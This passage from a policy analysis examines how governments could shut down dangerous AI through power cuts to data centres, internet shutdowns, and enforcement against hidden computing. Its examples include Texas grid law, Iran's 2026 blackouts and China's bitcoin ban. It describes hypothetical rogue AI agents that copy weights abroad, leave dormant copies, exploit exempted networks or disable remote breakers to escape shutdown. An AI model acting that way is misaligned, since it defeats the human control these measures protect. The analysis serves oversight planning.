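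Another section of the act, 215A, lets the Secretary order emergency measures after the president has declared a grid security emergency, for example because of a cyberattack. This might cover an agent that was attacking the grid, but it would be much harder to apply to one that was only extorting money from hospitals.

Texas has gone further than the federal government in legislating for disconnection. Its Senate Bill 6 of 2025 covers the area that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages, which accounts for about 90 per cent of the state's power demand. The law firm Butler Snow's *Texas legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation* explains that large, non-critical users connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025 must accept cuts whenever ERCOT sheds load. A voluntary programme would also pay users of 75 MW or more to reduce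 demand or switch to backup power on request, according to Utility Dive.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) also allows ERCOT, once it has used nearly every other resource, to have a utility require a large customer either to start its backup generators or to reduce its load. Both options relieve the grid equally well, but only reducing load might stop any computers.

In July 2026, the Texas Public Utility Commission applied the law to a data centre planned for the same site as an existing wind farm. The commission required the data centre to be able to take its whole load off the grid within 30 minutes in an emergency, by a physical breaker if necessary, Utility Dive reports. The companies had argued that the state could restrict only enough load to offset the generation the grid was losing. ERCOT replied that developers could then pair a huge data centre with a token generator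 and escape most of the cuts, according to the law firm White & Case. The commission sided with ERCOT.

The Texas ruling makes it hard to argue that quick disconnection is technically impossible or too great a burden for the industry. But the 30-minute deadline starts when an instruction is given in a grid emergency, and Texas officials would need a different law to order a disconnection because of what a model was doing. They would also have to require that the computers stop, since a site with generators can keep running them after it is disconnected from the grid.

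The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would not fill this gap because, as DW points out, it relies on companies to disable their own systems and provides no physical switch. Colgan and colleagues similarly think that current proposals in general concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

A government would also need the grid operators' help to disconnect several large sites at once. Generators keep producing briefly after demand drops, so frequency and voltage rise. In July 2026, PJM needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within its limits, and suffered no serious damage. Operators who knew in advance could reduce generation as the sites disconnected, but a minister who ordered the disconnection without telling them could cause a wider failure.

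Regulators are now collecting information that would help. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) says the organisation must act now to reduce the risks from large computing loads. In May, NERC issued an alert asking grid planners to obtain data centres' UPS settings and find out how quickly the centres reconnect. Planners want this information to prevent another accident like the one in Virginia, but the government could use the same records to identify which sites will keep running after a disconnection.

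### The Chinese grid

Chinese officials have fewer legal obstacles, since the state owns the main grid companies. Local governments prepare annual plans for "orderly electricity use" that set the order in which customers face cuts during a shortage. Many provinces rationed power to factories in the autumn of 2021. In August 2022, when a drought reduced hydropower in Sichuan, the province ordered industrial users in 19 of its 21 cities and prefectures to stop production for six days, then extended the order.

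These cases show that Chinese officials can cut power to a very large number of businesses without going to court. They are weaker evidence that officials could shut down a data centre whose operator wants to keep running. The factories knew about the cuts, had little reason to defy them, and could not make steel or batteries on emergency generators. No Chinese authority has publicly reported cutting power to a data centre to stop an AI system. The 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is a closer precedent, because some miners hid.

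Backup power also limits the Chinese state's ability to shut down a data centre by cutting its electricity. China's national design standard for data centres calls for a backup supply at the most important class of site, normally with 12 hours of fuel if it uses diesel generators. Such a site could keep computing for about 12 hours after State Grid cut its power. But the leadership can instruct the grid company, the police and the fuel supplier on the same day, and send someone into the building well before the diesel runs out. This works only if local officials carry out the instruction and know which building to enter.

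Under rules from 2023, China also requires an official energy review before construction of any project that will use 5 million kilowatt-hours or more a year. That is an average of about 0.6 MW, or roughly 600 H100-equivalents, far less than the 10 MW at which satellite searches begin to fail. But an operator could avoid the review by moving servers into an existing factory, and the provincial and local authorities that carry out most reviews often want the investment.

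### Refusing power to a site that does not exist yet

A government has more leverage over a data centre before it is built. It does not need to prove an emergency or act within minutes, and no hospital depends on the site yet. Backup generators are also little help to the developer, because a 100 MW site would need 20 lorries of diesel every day, and American air-quality permits normally restrict how long emergency generators can run.

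Developers badly want grid connections. ERCOT had more than 233 GW of large-user applications pending in July 2026, and Texas has begun to review them in groups, starting with Batch Zero, according to E&E News' *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers*. Under Senate Bill 6, an applicant must pay $100,000 towards the studies and disclose whether it controls the site and whether it is considering similar projects elsewhere in Texas. It must also disclose whether it has generators for at least half of its demand, which an official planning a shutdown would need to know.

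None of these questions is about what the computers will do, but utilities elsewhere have asked that. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining of at least 50 kW. If a customer declares another use and the utility discovers mining within five years of connection, it can charge the customer different connection costs. A regulator could ask the operator of a new data centre whether it will train frontier models there, and make a false answer grounds for disconnection. The utility's engineers could not check the answer, so an AI regulator would have to.

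Other governments already attach conditions to grid connections. Ireland requires new data centres to provide their own electricity generation, and Singapore allocates capacity by competition. Neither policy is aimed at AI safety, and Ireland's could make a later shutdown harder, because a data centre with a power station nearby depends less on the grid.

A refusal is slow to take effect. It does not stop the chips already running, and a developer whose application fails can look for space in existing buildings, go to another state or country, or buy gas turbines. Turbines also need permits, but the disputes over Colossus show that a determined company can install dozens while the arguments continue. Refusals also harm everyone who wanted a data centre for ordinary purposes, unless the government can tell the dangerous projects from the rest.

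Energy rules could still supplement chip tracking and legal orders, because they fail for different reasons. A smuggled chip missing from customs records still draws electricity, and a developer that ignores a regulator may still need a larger grid connection next year. The most useful requirement would probably be a tested way to cut power downstream of the backup system. A regulator could require every new site above, say, 20 MW to install breakers between the uninterruptible power supply and the AI servers, keep essential services on separate circuits, and demonstrate a shutdown once a year.

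If officials could operate such a breaker remotely, a hacker or the AI system might also be able to operate or disable it. A breaker that only a person on site can open is safer but slower, and it works only if that person is willing to act.

Cutting the power also leaves the model weights on the disks. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system may have left dormant copies on other devices, and that relaxing the restrictions before removing the threat would bring back the original danger. Somebody would therefore have to search the machines before the utility reconnected the site, and every other customer in the building would have to wait until the search was finished.

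## Cutting off internet and telephone networks

Officials who cannot quickly cut a data centre's power may be able to cut its network connections, which governments have much more practice doing. In 2026 Iran disconnected most of its 90 million people for 88 days, and Uganda, Iraq and Sudan imposed shorter national shutdowns. But these governments wanted to stop people from communicating, and some AI work hardly needs a network.

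### Ways to disconnect a country

The simplest way for a government to cut off internet access is to order phone companies to do it. On 13 January 2026, two days before a presidential election, Uganda's communications regulator told mobile operators to suspend public internet access from six in the evening. According to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), traffic at the exchange where Ugandan networks pass data to one another fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1. Cloudflare, an American company that handles traffic for many websites, received almost no traffic from Uganda for the next four days. The two largest operators, MTN and Airtel, belong to foreign private groups, but they need Ugandan licences, and they obeyed the order.

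An operator can stop mobile data in a single district while leaving phone calls on. Governments can also time a cut precisely. Ohlsen (2026), in *Natural disasters and government interference*, counts ten shutdowns in Sudan over eleven days in April. Each lasted about three and a half hours and was meant to prevent cheating in national exams.

A carrier can also withdraw its routes. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, and each one announces to its neighbours which addresses it can deliver data to, through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). If a network withdraws its announcements, its machines stay on, but routers elsewhere no longer have a route to them. Grenada's main provider apparently did this by accident in February 2026. Its traffic fell to zero as its announced addresses disappeared.

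Withdrawing routes cuts off everyone on the network, including banks and government offices. Filtering is more selective because the routes stay in place, and equipment at the border or inside each carrier discards any data that the state has not approved. Iran used both methods in January 2026. It withdrew its routes for IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, but kept most of those for the older IPv4. Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) explains that keeping these routes allowed the authorities to give access to chosen people and organisations.

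How fast a government can disconnect its country depends on how many companies it has to reach. In Iran, a state-owned company runs the gateways to foreign networks. In 2012 the monitoring firm Renesys counted the companies in each country that connected directly to foreign networks. It judged disconnection easy in the 61 countries with only one or two, and very hard in the 32 with more than 40. China's three state-owned carriers and supervised gateways make disconnection easier there than the country's size would suggest. The American government would need dozens of private carriers, and the cloud companies that own fibre, to act at the same time. Any company that challenged the order in court before complying would leave a route open.

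### What happens to AI when the network goes down

The effect on an AI system depends on how much data has to cross the place where the government makes the cut.

| Use of AI | What it needs from outside networks | After a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot served from a distant data centre | A small flow of text between user and server | Stops if the cut separates user and server |
| Training run inside one site | Very little once the training data has arrived | Can continue |
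| Training run across several sites | Frequent exchange of very large updates | Stops or slows sharply |
| Model on a local machine | Nothing | Can continue, but cannot reach other systems |

A chatbot is the easiest of these to interrupt, but it also needs the least bandwidth. Even a slow link can carry a lot of text, so one satellite terminal could serve a large office. Cutting connections at the border stops a user in Tehran from reaching a chatbot hosted in California, but not necessarily one hosted in Tehran.

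A training run inside one building can continue without internet or telephone connections because its heaviest traffic runs between its own machines. The developer can copy the training data there beforehand. A training set of 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), stored at four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes, which fits on three large hard disks. Engineers who normally work remotely would have to come to the site, and over several months a shortage of staff or spare parts might cause problems.

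Training across several sites is much more vulnerable than training at one site. Two sites with a connection of 100 gigabits per second can send the 200 gigabytes of updates for a model with 100 billion weights in 16 seconds, but the same transfer takes nearly four and a half hours over a satellite link of 100 megabits per second. Some training methods exchange updates less often, so a slow link would delay them less. Large companies also connect their sites with private or leased fibre, which keeps working when public internet providers withdraw their routes. The government would have to find the owner of that fibre and order it to disconnect the line.

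A model on a local machine can run without a connection. If it is an agent attacking other computers, cutting the connection would stop the attacks, at least from that machine. It would also block remote commands to shut the agent down or delete its weights, so officials should try those commands before disconnecting the site, or send someone to the building to do this in person.

Cutting off the internet can also prevent a model from being copied abroad, but only if it happens before the transfer finishes. A 200-gigabyte model takes about 27 minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second.

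### Iran's two shutdowns in 2026

Iran first cut itself off from the internet on 8 January, during mass protests. Shortly before noon UTC, the IPv6 address space that its networks announced fell by 98.5 per cent, according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* (2026). Traffic began to fall at 16:30. The country was offline by 18:45, according to Kentik's *Iran Goes Dark as Government Cuts Itself Off from Internet* (2026). Someone with a fast connection that stayed up for those two and a quarter hours could have sent the 200-gigabyte model abroad five times.

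Filterwatch (2026) found that this shutdown, unlike earlier ones, also disrupted domestic networks and phone services. Internet traffic stayed near zero until 27 January, apart from two brief returns.

The second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Traffic fell to well under 1 per cent of its previous level. It started to recover on 26 May, when Cloudflare (2026) measured a peak of 40 per cent of the year's maximum, with more than nine-tenths of web requests coming from Tehran. Traffic later settled at about 59 per cent of its pre-shutdown level, according to Ohlsen.

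Iran's communications minister put the direct cost of the shutdown at $35.7 million a day. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, cites independent estimates of $70 million to $80 million a day, including indirect damage. Over 88 days, that is $3.1 billion by the minister's figure and $6.2 billion to $7 billion by the independent estimates. These totals are rough because the war was damaging the economy at the same time. Mint's *The longest internet blackout in history Is crippling Iran’s economy* (2026) quotes an economist who estimates that about 10 million jobs depend directly or indirectly on the country's digital economy.

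Some people stayed connected throughout. The National's *Iranians reach 120 days without internet as blackout continues* (2026) describes a domestic network of approved sites, a small number of unfiltered SIM cards, and a privileged service called "Internet Pro". These exemptions kept parts of the economy going, but they would be a weakness in an AI emergency. An AI agent that had broken into an exempted bank or ministry could use its connection, and the officials who granted the exemptions might not know about the break-in.

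Some Iranians also got around the shutdown with smuggled Starlink terminals, which are illegal in Iran. In January the authorities jammed the signals. Philenews' *Ιράν* (2026) reports that about 30 per cent of data packets failed to arrive at first, and up to 80 per cent in some areas. Jamming takes continuous effort and works area by area. On 30 September, a deputy communications minister said that if Starlink became widespread, the state would have to cut the country's electricity in a crisis because it could no longer cut the internet. Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026) treats this as an unusually direct admission that the shutdown had relied on equipment the state physically controls.

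Cutting off electricity would disconnect households that have a satellite dish but no generator, while a data centre with both would keep running and stay online until its fuel ran out.

### Russia's mobile restrictions

Russia has mostly restricted mobile internet and left fixed lines working. The restrictions began in spring 2025, and the government explains them as a security measure. Since September 2025, carriers have kept a "white list" of approved sites available during shutdowns. CNews' *Вместо миллиарда сайтов доступны несколько десятков* (2026), citing the newspaper Kommersant, reports that more than 60 per cent of mobile internet sessions in the first half of 2026 took place under some restriction. The lists contained only a few dozen sites and differed between carriers. In early August they still left out Sberbank, the country's largest bank.

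Moscow lost mobile internet for nearly all of March 2026. Businesses there lost at least 3 billion roubles ($34.8 million) in the first five days, according to an estimate in The Insider's *They destroyed all of Moscow’s competitive advantages*. Shops near the Kremlin took only cash because their tills could not reach the servers that ran their loyalty schemes. Mobile data use in the first half of the year was down 30 per cent in Moscow and more than 40 per cent in four other regions, according to one operator's figures in CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026).

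Russia's parliament has passed a law that lets the Federal Security Service cut off access when it sees a need, according to *Безстрокова ізоляція* from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал. The authorities can now use this power fairly routinely. BFM.ru's *В центре Москвы — трехдневные ограничения интернета* (2026) describes restrictions in central Moscow that began in late October because Vladimir Putin was attending two summits there. Carriers were expected to keep the restrictions in place for three days.

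These measures would barely affect an AI developer. Data centres use fixed fibre lines, and so do the homes and offices where Russians could still get online over Wi-Fi. A mobile shutdown might interrupt drones or vehicles that an AI system controls over the phone network, but not the system itself.

### How China blocks foreign AI services

China blocks particular foreign services permanently and leaves most of its network running. Its filtering system, known abroad as the Great Firewall, gives false answers when a computer looks up the address of a banned site. It also discards data sent to banned addresses and breaks off connections whose opening messages name a banned site. Services blocked in mainland China include ChatGPT and, since 2023, Hugging Face. In February 2023, Nikkei reported that regulators had told large Chinese technology companies not to offer ChatGPT through their own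 products.

American companies also keep Chinese users out. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking Chinese access to the interface through which programmers use its models. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere in the world that are mostly Chinese-owned.

A determined user can get past both barriers. A virtual private network, or VPN, sends the user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a server abroad, which hides the site being visited from the firewall and the user's location from the site. Resellers provide accounts and foreign phone numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Total use in China is much harder to estimate because users hide their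 location.

The blocking has probably helped a good deal to keep ordinary users on registered Chinese chatbots, which are free and need no VPN. It is much less useful for keeping a dangerous model away from a skilled group, which needs only one working connection. The firewall also can't stop people from using an open-weight model once somebody has brought a copy into the country.

China could block far more than it does. On 20 August 2025, the firewall broke off ordinary encrypted web connections between China and the rest of the world for 74 minutes. Cloudflare's *Online outages* (2025) lists firewall problems among that quarter's technical faults. Even if the disruption was an accident, it showed that the equipment can interrupt most of the country's web traffic with the outside world at once.

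### A global shutdown against a rogue AI

A national shutdown would not contain an AI system that had already copied itself to many countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines whether the United States could shut down the whole internet to stop such a system. The paper assumes that the AI is spread around the world or soon will be, that it can survive without human maintainers, and that the government has already concluded it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. It considers only actions the United States could take alone and at short notice, and does not cover more local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre.

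The first method would be to withdraw routes. If all the backbone companies that connect the world's networks withdrew their BGP announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But Vermeer thinks most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and there is no published list of them. Monitoring systems would also detect the change and might reverse it automatically. An attacker could instead misuse the certificates in BGPSec, a security extension to BGP, but few networks have adopted it. In a 2022 survey, only 15 per cent of respondents had reviewed or tested it.

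Another method would be to attack the domain name system (DNS), which translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine are headquartered in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all countries friendly to the United States, so Vermeer considers this the more feasible option. However, other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would not fail until about a day later.

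A fault in May 2026 gave some idea of what happens when domain names stop working. The registry for German ".de" addresses began to issue invalid digital signatures, and servers around the world that check signatures refused to look up any .de site. People who relied on those servers could not reach the sites by name, but a program that had stored the numerical addresses could still have reached the same machines. Vermeer expects a capable AI to use stored addresses in this way, since names exist mainly for people's convenience.

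The last method is to physically disable internet exchanges and submarine cables. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites, connections within each country and companies' private links would remain. Vermeer concludes that complete physical disconnection is impossible within a useful amount of time.

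Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise this without the internet. Meanwhile, hospitals, payment systems and power companies would lose services they depend on.

Vermeer seems right that a global shutdown is unlikely to work, mainly because one government cannot command so many foreign companies in a few hours. The argument that the AI would find other routes is more speculative. The AI would need to control the right network equipment to reroute large amounts of data, and a slow satellite link would seriously hinder a system that has to copy hundreds of gigabytes. Vermeer accepts that cutting the busiest connections could seriously impede the AI's spread. A partial shutdown might therefore give governments more time, which would help if they had already prepared a response.

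The paper's alternatives are no more reassuring. One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Another is to use specialised AI programs to compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer thinks these might be more effective, but they do not exist yet and could also get out of control. Vermeer recommends preparing coordinated action with other countries and, above all, preventing such an emergency.

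### What participants wanted in RAND's exercises

RAND has also tested how people might make such a decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, drones, and water and power systems. A week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

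In every exercise, participants doubted that the government could shut down such physical systems on a large scale. They wanted to know which ones were most dangerous and how to switch off only those. They asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug first, but had nothing more precise than the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, so they used that. Private companies own most of the equipment, so a targeted shutdown would need their help. Some participants suggested building physical switches into the machines, in case an attacker had taken over the software.

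The first decision was harder because nobody knew who was attacking. Participants thought the United States should prepare for war if the attacker was China, but they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they could not do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the second half of the scenario, participants learned that an AI was to blame, which real officials might not learn for weeks. The exercises are therefore better evidence of what a government would lack than of what it would decide. An agency could already compile a list of equipment, its owners and its connections.

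### The American president's emergency power

The US president may already have the legal power to close communications networks. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations and other transmitting equipment, or put them under government control, after proclaiming a war, threat of war, public disaster or other national emergency. This broad wording might cover mobile networks, Wi-Fi and satellite terminals. Congress extended the section to wired communications in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, but the president can use it on wired networks only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States.

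This difference matters because data centres rely on fibre. A president could probably call a rogue AI a national emergency, but calling it a threat of war would be harder if an American company had built it and no foreign state was involved. The government would also owe the networks' owners fair compensation. No president has used the section to shut down any part of the internet, so no court has decided whether it applies to modern networks or how it fits with constitutional free speech protections.

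The government has a narrower procedure for mobile phones. Under Standard Operating Procedure 303, which dates from 2006, the Department of Homeland Security can coordinate a shutdown of mobile service in a particular area, for example to stop someone from setting off a bomb by phone. The department has kept most of the text secret, and a federal appeals court largely upheld that secrecy in 2015. The procedure at least gives officials and carriers an agreed way to confirm that an order is genuine. An equivalent for data centres would need a similar contact list covering every carrier with a line into each building.

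## Illegal operators, smuggled chips and uncooperative local officials

All the powers described so far depend on people carrying out orders, including people who would earn more by ignoring them. No government has tried to shut down AI computing nationwide against the owners' wishes. The closest precedent is China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining, which also targeted buildings full of specialised chips that use a lot of electricity.

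### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners' computers make huge numbers of guesses at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and whoever finds an answer first earns new bitcoins. Most miners join a pool, which divides the guessing and the rewards among its members. A pool can see its members' internet addresses, which indicate the country each member is in.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collected this information from four mining pools with about 37 per cent of the network's computing power. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, used it to estimate that China's share of world mining had already fallen from 75.5 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021. Three of the four pools had Chinese founders, so the sample may have overstated China's share.

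China's government cracked down on Bitcoin mining in June 2021. Anyone can estimate the network's total computing power from the public record of solved puzzles, without knowing where the miners are. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that this total fell by 38 per cent in June, so many machines did stop. Some soon restarted abroad, and Kazakhstan's share of world mining more than doubled between April and August. The four pools recorded practically no mining in China in July and August.

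Then, in September, China's recorded share jumped to 22.3 per cent. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) argues that nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. Many miners had probably never stopped, and had used foreign proxy servers to hide their location until they felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. The fall in the network's total computing power supports this explanation. If China still had 46 per cent of the network when the ban began, and the whole 38 per cent drop happened there, Chinese miners with 8 per cent of the original network kept working, or about 13 per cent of what remained.

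Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), a survey of mining companies, has no data on China's share, as CoinGeek points out. The more recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. Hashrate Index combines pool data with information on sales of mining machines and on the software that runs them, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) gives the figure for late 2025, and Philpot (2026), in an update with the same title, gives the figure for early 2026.

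| Date | China's estimated share of world mining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Locations from four pools |
| April 2021 | 46% | Locations from four pools |
| July and August 2021 | About 0% | Locations from four pools, which miners could disguise |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Locations from four pools |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Locations from the pools |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | Pools, machine sales and software |
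| First quarter of 2026 | 11.7% | Pools, machine sales and software |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | Pools, machine sales and software |

Philpot's estimate of Chinese mining power fell by 14 per cent in a quarter in early 2026, after a crackdown in Xinjiang, in the far west, where about 400,000 machines went offline in December 2025. In the latest edition, Philpot says that enforcement in Xinjiang is still reducing illegal mining. But between the first and third quarters of 2026, Chinese mining shrank by 8 per cent while the whole network shrank by 12 per cent, because a low bitcoin price made old machines unprofitable everywhere. The low price alone could therefore explain the later decline.

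China's share of mining has fallen by almost three-quarters since April 2021, but the amount of mining there has grown. The Cambridge figures imply that Chinese miners made about 40 × 10^18 guesses per second in January 2022, and Philpot's latest estimate is 115 × 10^18. Newer machines guess faster, so the number of machines need not have tripled. If they use 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses, as fairly modern machines do, they draw between 2.3 and 3.5 GW, roughly as much power as all of China's AI chips would have needed at the end of 2025. The estimate is uncertain, but an illegal industry of roughly this size seems to have survived for five years in a country where the state owns the grid.

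### How far mining resembles AI computing

Mining machines and AI servers both draw steady power, produce a lot of heat and fit inside an ordinary industrial building. The Cambridge researchers say illegal miners have relied on off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. A small group of AI servers could be hard to find for the same reasons.

But a mining machine costs a few thousand dollars at most and works independently. A miner can spread 1,000 machines over ten villages and lose almost no output, since each machine exchanges very little data with the mining pool. An AI chip costs around ten times as much, and a conventional training run needs thousands of them linked by very fast connections. The mining ban's record therefore understates how well China could stop a frontier training run. It is a better guide to whether China could stop people running copies of a finished model,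 which takes far fewer chips.

In other ways an AI ban would be harder to enforce. An inspector can recognize an illegal mining machine on sight, but would have to learn what an AI server is computing to know whether it is breaking the ban. China's leaders had little use for bitcoin, but they want a large AI industry, so they would have to forbid some projects while encouraging others that look the same from outside. Miners could also take their machines to Kazakhstan or Texas, which solved much of China's problem without inspectors having to find them. A government worried about a dangerous model would not be satisfied if the project moved abroad.

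Outsiders know about illegal bitcoin mining only because every miner has to send its results to a pool, whereas people running hidden AI models don't have to report to anyone. If 12 per cent of the world's AI computing were hidden in China, no public source would reveal it as clearly as the bitcoin network reveals illegal mining.

### Why local officials shield companies

A government that relies on local officials to enforce its rules has what economists call a principal-agent problem. The principal (here the leadership in Beijing) wants a rule enforced, while the agent (a mayor or provincial official) has other aims and knows more about what is happening locally. Chinese local leaders advance their careers by bringing in growth, investment and prestige. A data centre with 10,000 AI chips brings several hundred million dollars of investment, and the harm from a dangerous model would probably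 fall mostly on people elsewhere.

The case of Xiao Yi, a former Party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, shows how far an official may go. TechNode's *Corrupt Chinese official case offers clues on the country's crypto mining ban* (2021) reports that in 2017 Xiao led a delegation to Germany that helped to arrange a $1.69 billion deal with a mining company for what the parties called a "supercomputer computing service center". The local firm, Jiumu Group Genesis Technology, at one point ran more than 160,000 mining machines. At about 1.4 kW each, a typical figure then, the machines would have drawn some 220 MW, enough to run and cool roughly 160,000 H100s.

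Shen (2023) reports in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* that the mining used a tenth of the city's electricity. Xiao helped the firm pose as a big-data and cloud-computing business and told it to "put up a performance" when other officials came to inspect. VOI's *Chinese Government Official Sentenced To Life In Prison For Illegal Operations* reports prosecutors' claim that Xiao ordered city departments to falsify statistics and reclassify the electricity.

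These deceptions would defeat several of the methods for finding AI computing. An operation of this size could not hide its power demand, so officials altered the records about it. They could conceal an illegal AI project more easily, because its site would already be an AI data centre and would not need to be disguised as one.

The leadership eventually caught Xiao. Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023) reports that a court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison in August 2023 for abuse of power and for taking more than 125 million yuan ($17.4 million) in bribes. The bribes were separate from the mining, so the sentence does not show how severely an otherwise honest official would be punished for shielding a company. Xiao had also supported the miners from 2017 to 2021, and an AI developer protected for four years could finish many training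 runs.

During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, some local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong similarly protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, switching off air monitors and delaying enforcement. Automatic monitors later made falsification harder. When cities installed them, recorded levels of coarse particles immediately rose by about a third, which suggests the earlier readings were much too low.

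The central government then sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. In AI, such teams would need people who can read computer code, and they would have to arrive at the right time. If a team spent 30 days in each province every two years, a 100-day training run that began on a random date would have only about an 18 per cent chance of overlapping with a visit ((30 + 100)/730), and the team would still have to choose the right building. Inspectors who miss a polluting factory can catch it later because it pollutes every year, but an illegal training run may be over before they arrive, and they would then need old records to detect it.

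### How evenly China enforces its AI rules

There is little evidence on AI itself. *State of AI Safety in China* (2025) describes enforcement by the Cyberspace Administration and the science ministry as campaign-style, selective and uneven. In a campaign, an agency concentrates on one kind of offence for a few months, punishes many offenders at once and then turns to something else. The 2025 campaign against more than 3,500 AI products fits this description, since many of them had presumably operated for some time before anyone intervened.

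Selective enforcement can be a sensible use of a small staff. Companies also learn from it which rules the leadership cares about. Chinese regulators have focused most on political content, so a company has good reason to think that a forbidden answer about the Party will cause it more trouble than an incomplete test for dangerous capabilities.

Regulators in China, who have little independence, may also face pressure from the central government, local governments and companies. Anhui province promotes the speech-technology company iFlytek as a regional champion, and a city could similarly come to depend on a successful AI laboratory. Its officials might then let the laboratory under-report a training run or omit a bad test result. No leading Chinese laboratory is publicly known to have done this.

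Companies have evaded rules in related fields. The shopping company Pinduoduo built apps that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect excessive data and interfere with competitors' apps. Internal oversight in Chinese technology firms is usually weak, and a compliance officer who objects may find no support inside or outside the company. Party committees inside many firms and research institutes could report violations directly to Beijing, but if a committee's leading members also run the company, they would be reporting on themselves.

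### Where central campaigns succeed

Central government campaigns in China have worked when the leadership cared enough to keep watching. In Beijing, the average concentration of fine particles fell by about a third between 2013 and 2017, despite falsified data elsewhere. Air quality had become a political priority, inspectors came from outside the province, and residents could see the smog for themselves.

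Civil nuclear power is a better precedent for regulating a dangerous technology. China's nuclear safety regulator belongs to a ministry under Party leadership, so it is not independent in the Western sense. Most accounts still consider Chinese nuclear regulation a success. It depends on technical competence, a fair degree of openness and outside checks, including inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. This suggests that a Chinese AI regulator could be effective without independence from the Party, if the Party wanted it to find problems.

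Nuclear plants, however, are much easier to regulate than computers. A few state-owned companies run all of them, construction takes years, and nobody could disguise a reactor as a cold store. An accident would also do the most damage near the plant, which gives local leaders a strong reason to support the inspectors. The AI facilities most like nuclear plants are the clusters of 100,000 chips needed for the largest training runs, because they are few, expensive and conspicuous. The comparison gives little reassurance about a few hundred chips in a rented warehouse.

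Governments also have to keep enforcing a ban. China's cryptocurrency mining ban had its greatest effect in the first month, but the authorities were still shutting down large numbers of machines in Xinjiang four and a half years later. In November 2021 the government planned to charge miners punitive electricity prices, according to Singapore Management University's *China rectifies mining of cryptocurrency, plans to impose punitive electricity charges*. Such prices affect only miners that use the public grid and have been correctly identified.

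### Smuggled chips and American enforcement

The United States has also struggled to enforce its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers got between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of around 140,000 (CNAS, 2025).

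Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. Measured in computing power, the increase was much larger, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because smugglers had switched to newer models. Epoch AI made two estimates of the total up to the end of 2025. The first, based on cases of chips disappearing on their way to legal buyers, was 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second, based on evidence from dealers inside China, was 700,000. Combining the two gave the median of 660,000.

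The two results are close, but both depend on a few uncertain numbers. Two companies, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the cases that Epoch AI lists, and no court has yet established how many of those chips went to China. The estimate from dealers and ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 both take part of their method from the think tank's earlier work, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

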